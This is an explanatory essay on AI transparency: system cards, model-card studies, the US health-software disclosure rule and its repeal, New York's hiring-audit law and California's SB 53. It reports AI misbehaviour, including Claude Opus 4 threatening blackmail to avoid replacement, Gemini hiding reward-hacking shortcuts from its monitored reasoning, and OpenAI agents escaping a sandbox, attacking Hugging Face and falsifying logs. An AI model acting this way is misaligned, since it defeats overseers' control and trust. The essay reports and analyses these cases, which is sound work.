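OpenAI's card for its o3 and o4-mini models, published in April 2025, is about thirty pages long. It reports that o3 made false claims on 33% of the questions in a test about public figures, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. This result was probably unwelcome to OpenAI, because customers would expect a newer model to be more accurate.

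Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, published in May 2025, is about 120 pages long. It describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails saying that another AI would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new AI shared its values. The card also reports that an outside tester, Apollo Research, advised against releasing an early version. These admissions are more useful than a general warning that the model "may behave unexpectedly", because they describe what the model did and under what conditions.

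*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) discloses a training mistake by Google. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs that the model is cheating on its task. During one run, Google accidentally penalized the model for shortcuts that appeared in this reasoning. The penalty taught the model to leave some of its cheating out of its written reasoning. Shortcuts it openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

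If Google had published only the first figure, the mistake would have looked like a success. Publishing the second figure showed the harm and gave other developers a reason to check their own training. It also partly served Google's interests, because Google presented the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Disclosing one mistake doesn't guarantee that a company will disclose others, and outsiders cannot tell how many it has left out. A company might also be willing to publish an alarming result if it makes its model seem powerful.

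Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use the models and how that use affects the economy. Amazon, Google and OpenAI earned no points even for basic model information, which includes size and architecture. Much of this would interest a competitor, a copyright lawyer or an economist more than the daughter, who needs to know how often the chatbot gets a dose wrong.

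She would find something closer to that in the health section of OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5. The version of the model that reasons before it answers scored 46.2% on the hardest part of HealthBench, a test that compares a model's replies with criteria written by doctors. The score is a share of the available points, and a reply can lose points by leaving out useful advice even if everything in it is correct. OpenAI disclosed a real result that researchers can compare with other models' scores, but the number would probably mislead her, and she might conclude that more than half of the model's medical answers are wrong.

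### The man who led the writing

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in the autumn of 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he had worked at the company for three and a half years and was responsible for the reports for 12 launches. Explaining his decision in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough".

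He criticized the company's conduct more than its documents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him saying OpenAI is "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it hurries between launches. He praised his colleagues' intelligence and effort, and wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, where layers of backup prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He doesn't call any of the twelve reports false in either account. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring.

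A company can publish an accurate safety report and still not be careful enough. A system card describes the tests that staff ran before a launch. It may not show whether they had enough time, which worries they dropped to meet the date, or what they would have tested with another month. Robinson's experience of the company put him in a better position than almost any reader to judge these things. Still, his view of how much care is enough is one person's judgement, and OpenAI does sometimes act on its test results. Constantin reports that in the week Robinson resigned, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had failed the company's own safety tests.

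Robinson's job is also relevant to a common defence of paperwork, that writing a report makes its author think. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) describes him as neither a programmer nor a data scientist. He led the team that learned from the engineers what a model does and what its risks are, then explained this to interested outsiders. Such a team probably writes more clearly than engineers would, and its questions may help the engineers notice gaps. But engineers who only answer questions need not think through the whole document.

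### Who reads the cards?

Liang and colleagues tested whether model cards affect what people do. They chose 42 fairly popular models on Hugging Face that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A team member who worked for Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for them, which averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each. The researchers compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after adding the cards with downloads of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

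Researchers added model cards to 42 models in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, almost the same as the 2.4% rise in the comparison group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November 2022, within three weeks of both uploads, and the holiday applied equally to the comparison models. The larger batch showed no benefit, so the experiment gives only slight evidence that cards increase downloads.

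Even a clear increase in downloads would not show that people trusted the models more wisely. Suppose 100 organisations, 30 of them care homes, are about to download the smile detector. A card that reports its high error rate for older men should put off the care homes, so downloads would fall to 70 and trust would be better placed. A long, professional-looking card that omits the error rate might instead attract 30 more care homes, raising downloads to 130 even though trust would be worse placed. A useful experiment would record which users chose the model and how well it worked for them.

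For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Anamaria Crisan and three colleagues interviewed 30 people, who thought aloud while using different versions of a model card. They first interviewed experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics, then analysts who used machine learning models at work but had no formal training in them. Some versions of the card were ordinary documents, while others let readers try the model on their own sentences and explore how it performed on different kinds of text.

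Crisan and colleagues concluded that standard cards mainly suit experts, and that the analysts needed more guidance. Clear wording, visual cues, warnings and the chance to experiment helped make the cards accessible. Because the researchers asked the analysts to read the cards, the interviews do not show how many would open one unprompted. The researchers also did not measure whether the analysts' trust came to match the model's performance.

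Letting readers try a model comes close to what O'Neill meant by active inquiry, but it works only if they can recognise a wrong answer. The model in these interviews classified sentences as positive or negative. An analyst who types "I loved every minute of it" and gets "negative" knows at once that the model is wrong. The daughter can't tell whether the medicines chatbot's answers about her father's tablets are right, however often she asks. She could notice if it contradicted itself, but not if it gave the same wrong dose every time.

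Most other evidence about readers is indirect. Puhlfürß and colleagues note that the users of model cards are often developers themselves, which would explain why developers fill in the training section so often. Little published research examines who reads the much longer system cards, though journalists clearly do. Claude's blackmail threats made headlines around the world within days, and far more people read those stories than can have read the 120-page card. Journalists can therefore inform the public of an admission without everyone having to study the document. But they choose what is newsworthy, so the daughter probably heard about the blackmail and never saw a figure for medical questions.

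## What happened when the US made model cards compulsory in health care?

In January 2025, the US government began requiring software companies to supply a kind of model card for some of the medical software that hospitals use. This software makes predictions about patients, such as which of them are developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours. The government has since decided to end the requirement, and companies can stop supplying the information on 28 December 2026.

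The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, made both decisions. It runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Joining is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so companies that want to sell to them have little choice. According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's client alert, more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified software.

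### Thirty-one facts about each tool

In December 2023 ONC finalised HTI-1, a rule that required companies to provide 31 "source attributes" for every predictive tool they supplied as part of certified software. The attributes fall into nine groups. The right-hand column shows what a company might have written about an invented sepsis alert.

| Group | Attributes | Example for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
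| Details and output | 4 | Our company built and paid for the tool. It gives a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis in the next six hours. |
| Purpose | 4 | For nurses and doctors treating adults on general wards. It prompts an examination and does not replace one. |
| Uses to avoid | 2 | Not for children or maternity patients. It misses more cases in people with weak immune systems. |
| Development data | 4 | 400,000 admissions to three city teaching hospitals. Age is an input; race is not. |
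| Fairness process | 2 | We compared missed cases by sex and race before release. |
| Outside validation | 4 | A university tested the tool at one rural hospital. |
| Performance | 5 | It catches 80% of cases at the teaching hospitals and 62% at the rural one. |
| Maintenance | 4 | We check accuracy every year. We have no results from your hospital yet. |
| Updates | 2 | We retrain the tool every two years. |

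The two performance figures would be very useful to a rural hospital because they suggest that the tool would miss about 38 of every 100 sepsis cases there, compared with 20 at the teaching hospitals. But HTI-1 let companies say they had no information on several attributes, including outside validation and accuracy at the customer's own hospital. It also let them choose how to measure accuracy, so a hospital might struggle to compare two suppliers' tools.

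The outside figures matter because a tool can do much worse in a new hospital than its maker expects. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test, on more than 38,000 hospital stays, of a sepsis model from Epic, the largest American supplier of health record software. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic's own figures had suggested that the model was much more accurate, and the company later overhauled it.

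A nurse would see the alert and the score, but probably none of the 31 attributes. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), companies could offer the plain-language descriptions "via direct display, drill down, or link out", so a link to another page was enough. They had to give access only to a limited set of identified users, which need not include everyone who received alerts. This was sensible, because a nurse who gets a sepsis alert has to examine the patient, and knowing which hospitals supplied the training data hardly helps her. That information is more useful to the hospital committee that decides whether to switch the tool on and what score should trigger an alert.

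HTI-1 also required companies to manage the risks of their predictive tools. ONC expected hospitals to use the information to choose more accurate tools. It estimated that more sensitive sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years.

### Why the agency changed its mind

On 29 December 2025, ONC, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed dropping both requirements in a package of cuts called HTI-5. The agency gave four reasons in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025).

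Hardly anyone seemed to use the attributes. Software companies had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or the technical background to do so. The agency wrote that after a year of access, it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed even one. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume that hospitals and health professionals would find the information valuable when deciding whether to adopt or use a tool.

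The agency gave other reasons. It had found no research showing that the attributes helped hospitals evaluate AI, and it understood that the promised savings were not appearing. Makers of certified software complained that the requirements were burdensome, held back innovation and did not bind other technology companies selling similar tools. The agency conceded that it lacked the legal power to treat all these companies alike.

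The claim about clinicians comes from an April 2025 letter by the EHR Association, a trade group for companies that make electronic health records. The attributes had been compulsory for less than four months at that point. The companies know how people use their software, so they may well be right, but they also had to pay for the cards and stood to gain from repeal.

The agency also had a political motive. In January 2025 President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety and told agencies to review what they had done under it. ASTP/ONC noted that it had first proposed the attributes six months before Biden's order, but acknowledged that many of its aims matched the order's. In a separate order, Trump told agencies to reduce the cost of regulation, so ASTP/ONC was looking for rules to cut regardless of the evidence on model cards.

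The proposal's treatment of other features suggests that evidence of use had little effect on the agency's recommendations. The proposal reports that Epic's customers had used one feature to reconcile 66 million medications, which means comparing a patient's incoming drug list with the one already on file. The agency wanted to drop this requirement because it expected companies to keep such a popular feature anyway. It also wanted to drop a requirement for security tags, partly because only about 35 of 707 certified products had met it. Either argument can be reasonable, but the agency made the same recommendation whether use was heavy, light or unknown.

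The medication figures also show that software companies can count how often people use a feature, but the agency cited no such count for the attributes.

### What hospitals told California

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, objected on 27 February 2026, the last day for comments. His letter for the California Department of Justice (2026) draws on an inquiry his office began in August 2022 into how hospitals dealt with racial bias in commercial decision software. Many hospitals said they relied on the seller's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally could not see how the seller had built its models, because sellers treated this as a trade secret. Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this affected bias.

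Removing race as an input can leave the bias in place. Bonta cites a 2019 study in which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that chose patients for extra care. The software used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less and the software underestimated their needs.

A model card might have exposed this fault, but only to a careful reader. A statement that race was not an input would have been true and reassuring. The important entry would have been the description of the output. Someone who saw there that the score predicted costs could have asked which patients cost little because they can't get treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the scores with patients' health records, a much surer method than reading the seller's description.

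These findings show that hospitals lacked information, but not that HTI-1 gave them what they needed. The inquiry began more than two years before the attributes became compulsory, and the hospitals' complaints describe the problem that the attributes were supposed to solve. Bonta says that providers also told his office that clear, complete information from suppliers was important. This is evidence that they wanted the information, but it does not show whether they used it, which is what the agency had asked.

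His other evidence has the same weakness. In March 2025 the Coalition for Health AI collected over 150 responses from its members, which include health systems and technology companies, and about 90% rated transparency in AI as important. Like the patients who wanted to hear about every side effect, they might not use what they asked for. The coalition also tried out model cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, which is better evidence of interest because a pilot takes work. But no law required the health systems to take part, so a supporter of repeal could cite the pilot as proof that the market will supply model cards by itself.

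Bonta is more persuasive about a duty hospitals already have. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health care, and its regulations require providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs. HTI-1 made software companies disclose much of this information. After 28 December, hospitals will still have to make reasonable efforts to find it, even though the companies will no longer have to disclose it. Hospital compliance officers need very few of the 31 attributes, but they have a legal reason to look those up.

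Bonta wrote that if providers had trouble using the cards, the agency should revise the requirement instead of abandoning it. He did not claim that the cards worked well, and he warned that they can mislead. He pointed to a 2024 settlement between Texas and a health-AI company that the state had accused of making false claims to hospitals about its products.

### The final rule

ONC released the final version of HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. It removed 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), while the proposal would have removed 34. ONC dropped the model card requirement. It also dropped the duty to manage risks, including federal audits of how companies watch for drift, the loss of accuracy that can occur as patients and treatments change.

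Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a medical AI blog, describes the comments. A large majority opposed removing the model cards, and some argued that the real readers were a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. ONC acknowledged that transparency had value but replied that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, that the cost discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule.

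ONC's reply about clinicians does not answer the comment about committees. ONC had itself argued for HTI-1 by saying that organisations, as well as individual professionals, would value the attributes when deciding whether to adopt a tool. The proposal mentioned administrators, but the agency had no figures on what they read either. Leaving safety to the FDA is also only a partial answer, because many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, as Nonalgorithmic notes.

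ONC accepted a similar argument about privacy and security. It had proposed to remove all 13 criteria on that subject but kept them after most commenters objected, according to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026). Small and rural providers were especially worried because they had too little bargaining power to get security features written into their contracts. Gayed, who writes a newsletter for investors, defends treating model cards differently on the grounds that buyers cannot easily verify security for themselves, while how a company explains its AI is a design choice that the market can handle. But a small rural hospital cannot easily verify how a company trained its sepsis model either, and it has no more power to bargain for that information.

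Nobody has shown whether the cards were worth their cost. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the government's estimate that HTI-5 will save companies $108.1 million a year, or $1.55 billion in total at present value. That figure covers all the changes to the certification programme, so it cannot be compared with the $3 billion that ONC once expected from better sepsis tools. Both figures are forecasts. The EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

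### What would have settled the argument?

The agency had no public evidence that anyone used the cards, but that doesn't show that nobody did. The software's logs record clicks, but they belong to companies and hospitals, and committees rarely publish their minutes. Hospital staff could have read a card in 2025 and rejected the tool without leaving a public record.

Even a complete count of clicks could make a model card look useless when everyone who needed it had read it. In the Michigan study, Epic's model raised alerts in almost 7,000 hospital stays. If six committee members had each opened the card once before the hospital adopted the model, and no clinician had ever opened it, there would have been fewer than one opening per thousand of those stays.

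Bonta's office had been in touch with hospitals for years and had two months to answer the proposal, yet his letter does not name a hospital that rejected a tool, or even questioned a supplier, because of an attribute. If committees had been using the cards widely, he should have been able to find an example. Hospitals do have reasons to keep such cases private, since their contracts may be confidential and a patient's lawyer could use evidence that a tool was faulty. Clinicians probably ignored the cards, as people ignore most mandated disclosures, while some committees probably used them a little, though nobody has established how much.

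The requirement also had little time to work. The agency proposed repealing it just before its first anniversary, and it will end just before its second. Many hospitals must already have been using their predictive tools when the cards arrived, so they had few new decisions to make. Their choices were also limited, because a sepsis alert may come with the record system, which is hard to replace. A committee that disliked the card could switch the alert off or buy a separate tool. ONC's $3 billion was unlikely to appear within a year, because committees first had to read the cards, notice a weak tool and replace it with a better one, and doctors then had to treat sepsis earlier as a result.

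ONC could have collected better evidence before it decided. Logs of each reader's job and the date would have distinguished a committee's review from a nurse's click. A confidential survey could have asked hospitals which tools they had rejected, restricted or questioned after reading a card. Independent analysts could also have compared the accuracy stated on a sample of cards with the tools' results on local patients, since hospitals might have been better off not reading cards that were badly wrong.

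An experiment would have been better still. ONC could have picked 400 hospitals and sent the committees at a random half of them a short version of the card for each tool, leaving the rest with only a link in the software. After two years, analysts could have tested each hospital's sepsis alert on its own patients. Fewer missed cases in the first group, without more false alarms, would have justified requiring the cards. If committees had read the cards and kept the same tools, the agency would have had a far stronger case for repeal than the one it made.

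Government records can reveal a lot about AI if someone keeps them. *Nonalgorithmic* describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests. People reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, which raised the total to 84%. The public knows this because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued for the records. A similar record for model cards would have shown how many decisions hospitals changed after reading them.

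ONC could also have cut only part of the requirement, dropping the access built into clinical software but keeping a document for purchasers with the performance figures and the inputs that hospitals need to know about under Section 1557. It had been willing to trim another part of the same criterion, proposing that companies no longer have to support predictive tools built on data unlikely to be useful, such as a patient's type of phone number.

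Hospitals can still ask for the information. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. Researchers could later compare hospitals that did this with those that did not, but the result would be hard to interpret. This is because large hospitals with lawyers and data scientists are the most likely to insist on the information, and they would probably choose better tools anyway.

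## Do companies comply with the purpose of AI transparency laws or only the wording?

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that screens candidates with an automated tool must hire an independent auditor every year to check the tool for bias by sex and race. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law largely leaves employers to decide whether they have to publish anything, whereas the government knew which software companies had to supply model cards to hospitals.

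*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for these audits and notices in the autumn of 2023. They searched as a keen job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer, and found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. 124 of the employers had no openings in the city at the time, which explains some of the gap because notices usually appear beside job advertisements. But among the 267 that were hiring there, the students still found only 14 audits and 12 notices.

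Only 14 of the 267 employers published an audit, but the other 253 did not necessarily break the law. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence. An employer that counts the score slightly more than the interview would have to publish an audit, while one that uses the same software but counts them equally would not. Outsiders cannot see these weights, so they cannot work out the compliance rate. It would be 100% if only 14 employers used a covered tool, but 10% if 140 did.

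When researchers find nothing on an employer's website, the employer may not have a tool covered by the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may never have heard of the law. It may be waiting for an auditor, or have an audit that it is keeping private. It may send its notices by email, or have posted everything on a page that nobody can find. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, which is the problem *Null Compliance* is named after. Readers of these websites have little reason to suspect any particular employer, since it may have nothing to disclose, although economists expect silence to make readers suspicious.

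Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, wrote to the employers for the study, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. The law changed that employer's behaviour, but the change helps applicants only if the company's recruiters are fairer than its software, and no law requires the company to measure whether they are.

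### Bad audits stay in the drawer

Auditors report an impact ratio for each group of candidates, calculated by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing that figure.

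Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but the published audits may not be typical. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell short of 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the students began their search, and it did not reply when the researchers contacted it.

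Employers have a financial reason not to publish bad audits. Fines under Local Law 144 reach at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, if the city counts one violation a day. A discrimination case can cost much more, and a published audit with a low ratio gives the plaintiff a first piece of evidence. Suppose 100 employers each audit one tool, and half of the tools do badly. If 25 employers publish good results and only two publish bad ones, 93% of the public audits will show good results.

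*Null Compliance* cannot show that this happened. Its sample also over-represents employers that recruit Cornell graduates. The students did not apply for any of the jobs, so they could not have seen notices that employers send only to applicants. Even so, a job seeker can learn very little from a published ratio above 0.8 about the tools used by employers that published nothing.

The audits that did appear were not much use to applicants either. Most were tables with hardly any explanation. Auditors had left out 20% of the ratios because the group concerned made up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sensible, but most of the missing ratios were for indigenous people. One employer posted its audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be audits were audits, since large employers' websites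 also carry privacy notices, diversity reports and similar-looking statements.

### A regulator that waited for complaints

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, between July 2023 and June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 line to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, who write for a firm that sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to take the complaint to the employer.

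The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, some of them about the auditor's independence or the data. All 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have published an audit. Employers that had published nothing were not reviewed, which gave an employer with a doubtful audit another reason not to post it.

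The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it could hardly have found any by this method. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints and more technical help with reviews. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way of finding violations without them. *Null Compliance* says that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller found that the department could do so but rarely did.

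Enforcement may be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new data-analysis division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. An employer that has to write down which tools it uses and how much weight it gives them will at least have a record that an investigator can demand.

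### Two ways to ask about training data

California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act both require developers to describe their training data. AB 2013 asks for a "high-level summary of the datasets" that covers a dozen points, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points, whether any of it is under copyright, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. Developers may give the number of data points in general ranges. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who works on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, hoped AB 2013 would bring more openness, according to CalMatters (2025).

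The European Commission's template requires more detail about material from the web. Besides naming the main public datasets, most developers have to list the top tenth of the domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each. Smaller companies can list fewer.

AB 2013 requires more than the "new mix" of public data that Meta disclosed for LLaMA 2, but not necessarily much more. A developer might write, "We used publicly available web pages, licensed material and data from users, amounting to trillions of data points." This names kinds of source and gives a range, but a newspaper could not tell from it whether the developer used its articles. The newspaper could look for its own web address in the EU's list.

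The newspaper still could not tell whether the list was complete, and a small local paper might fall outside the top tenth. The EU's summary is therefore easier to use than California's but not much easier to assess. It is also too early to judge enforcement, because the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

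Elon Musk's company xAI, which had one of the two lowest scores in the 2025 Transparency Index, sued California three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argued that the required disclosures would reveal trade secrets and violate its right to free speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no general exemption for trade secrets, so a developer that wants to protect one has a reason to describe its data in general terms. This is worse for readers than a redaction, which would at least show that something is missing.

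### What SB 53 leaves to the company

California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, is a compromise. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits of the leading AI companies and a way to shut their models down. SB 53 dropped both requirements. The state Senate passed an early version of it by 37 votes to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), but *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that even this milder bill was weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and those that mirrored industry practice passed.

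SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, but the company sets the threshold for what counts as dangerous and decides how much detail to give. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the proper level of detail among the choices California still has to make. The law firm ZwillGen explains that the company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

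A company can also choose which of its promises become legally binding. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and said that its older and better-known safety policy would remain voluntary. A reasonable argument for this is that a company that can be fined for missing an ambitious target may stop setting ambitious targets. But readers now have to check which document a promise comes from to know whether it is legally binding.

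In the best-known allegation of a breach, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The dispute is over one sentence in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards for any such model, in case it acted against its developer's wishes. OpenAI read it as requiring them only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, which it said this model had not been shown to do. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the allegation and regards the wording as ambiguous.

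This dispute could not have arisen in the same way before 2026. The Midas Project could quote a published promise that the law made enforceable, as SB 53's supporters wanted. But OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and then supplied the interpretation under which it had complied. Courts often interpret an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks, so a developer has little reason to remove ambiguities before someone complains.

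A developer can also stay within its framework by loosening it. SB 53 allows this as long as the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which makes the change easier to notice but does not prevent it. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has warned that many of them are quietly retreating from their commitments.

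### The break-in that nobody had to report

The other main duty in SB 53 is to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. An unusually serious incident tested this duty in the law's first summer.

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could hack. It had confined them to a computing environment without internet access and switched off some of their usual safeguards. AI agents built on the models found an unknown flaw in the software, got onto the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. Investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a secret message board and that 700 had joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

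On 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, show why. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical incident. Three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a full catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth could apply, and it has several conditions:

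- The model used deceptive techniques against its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.
- It showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they thought the deception was arguable, because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, after the state had said that no report was due, the outside investigators reported that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which strengthened the case for deception. On the second condition, the evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill and does not seem to have been designed to make the models deceive OpenAI. The third condition is the hardest to meet, since almost any improvement in a model's abilities arguably raises the risk of catastrophe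 a little, and the law does not define how much is material.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer has to report an incident only once it knows how serious the incident was, although the purpose of a report is to help the government find that out. The objection is stronger because the company makes the first judgement about its own incident. A New York employer has the same kind of discretion when it decides whether its hiring tool is covered, and in both cases it is hard for outsiders to interpret the company's silence.

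A report would not have told the public much in any case. According to Arnold and Llerena, it needs little more than the date and a short summary, and would have been exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) will publish a summary of the incidents reported to it, but the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires it to leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. According to Cal OES, large developers must also send the state regular, confidential summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

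The public knows about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it themselves, and OpenAI later let outside investigators examine part of the incident. OpenAI's voluntary account contained more than SB 53 would have required even if the law had covered the incident. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed similar break-ins by their own models, which did not trigger SB 53 either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A company that has already been embarrassed by disclosing an incident stands to gain if its rivals must disclose theirs too, but that is no reason to reject OpenAI's proposal for a stronger law.

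At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The public cannot tell either. Anyone can check whether a company has posted a framework, but a year without a published incident report could mean that nothing reportable happened, companies reported in confidence, or they failed to report.

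### A shorter deadline in New York

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of California's 15 days. But Arnold and Llerena point out that New York, Illinois and California define such an incident identically. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore have raised the same doubts in New York, because a shorter deadline helps only once a company has accepted that an incident counts.

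Registration may be more useful. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration for large frontier developers. A register lets a regulator distinguish companies that failed to file required documents from those that did not have to file, which the enforcers of Local Law 144 could not do. The distinction is fairly easy to make for frontier AI, because few companies earn enough to qualify and revenue is easier to establish than how much weight an employer gives a score.

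According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), all three states have provisions that may let developers meet some of these duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028, and neither California nor New York has an equivalent rule in force.

### Saying too much or too little

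So far, the most serious legal threats to AI companies over their safety claims have come mostly from older laws against deceiving consumers. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It has not announced any finding against either company.

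States have gone further by suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June, and eight attorneys general followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's October article *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry. In November California also sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A company can evidently be sued over an incident that is too minor for SB 53's reporting rule.

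These cases are closer than SB 53 to the concerns of the woman with the medicines chatbot, because they deal with everyday harm to ordinary users. If the company behind her chatbot advertised it as "safe for older people" without testing it on them, a consumer-protection suit might make it drop the misleading claim, but she still wouldn't know the chatbot's error rate.

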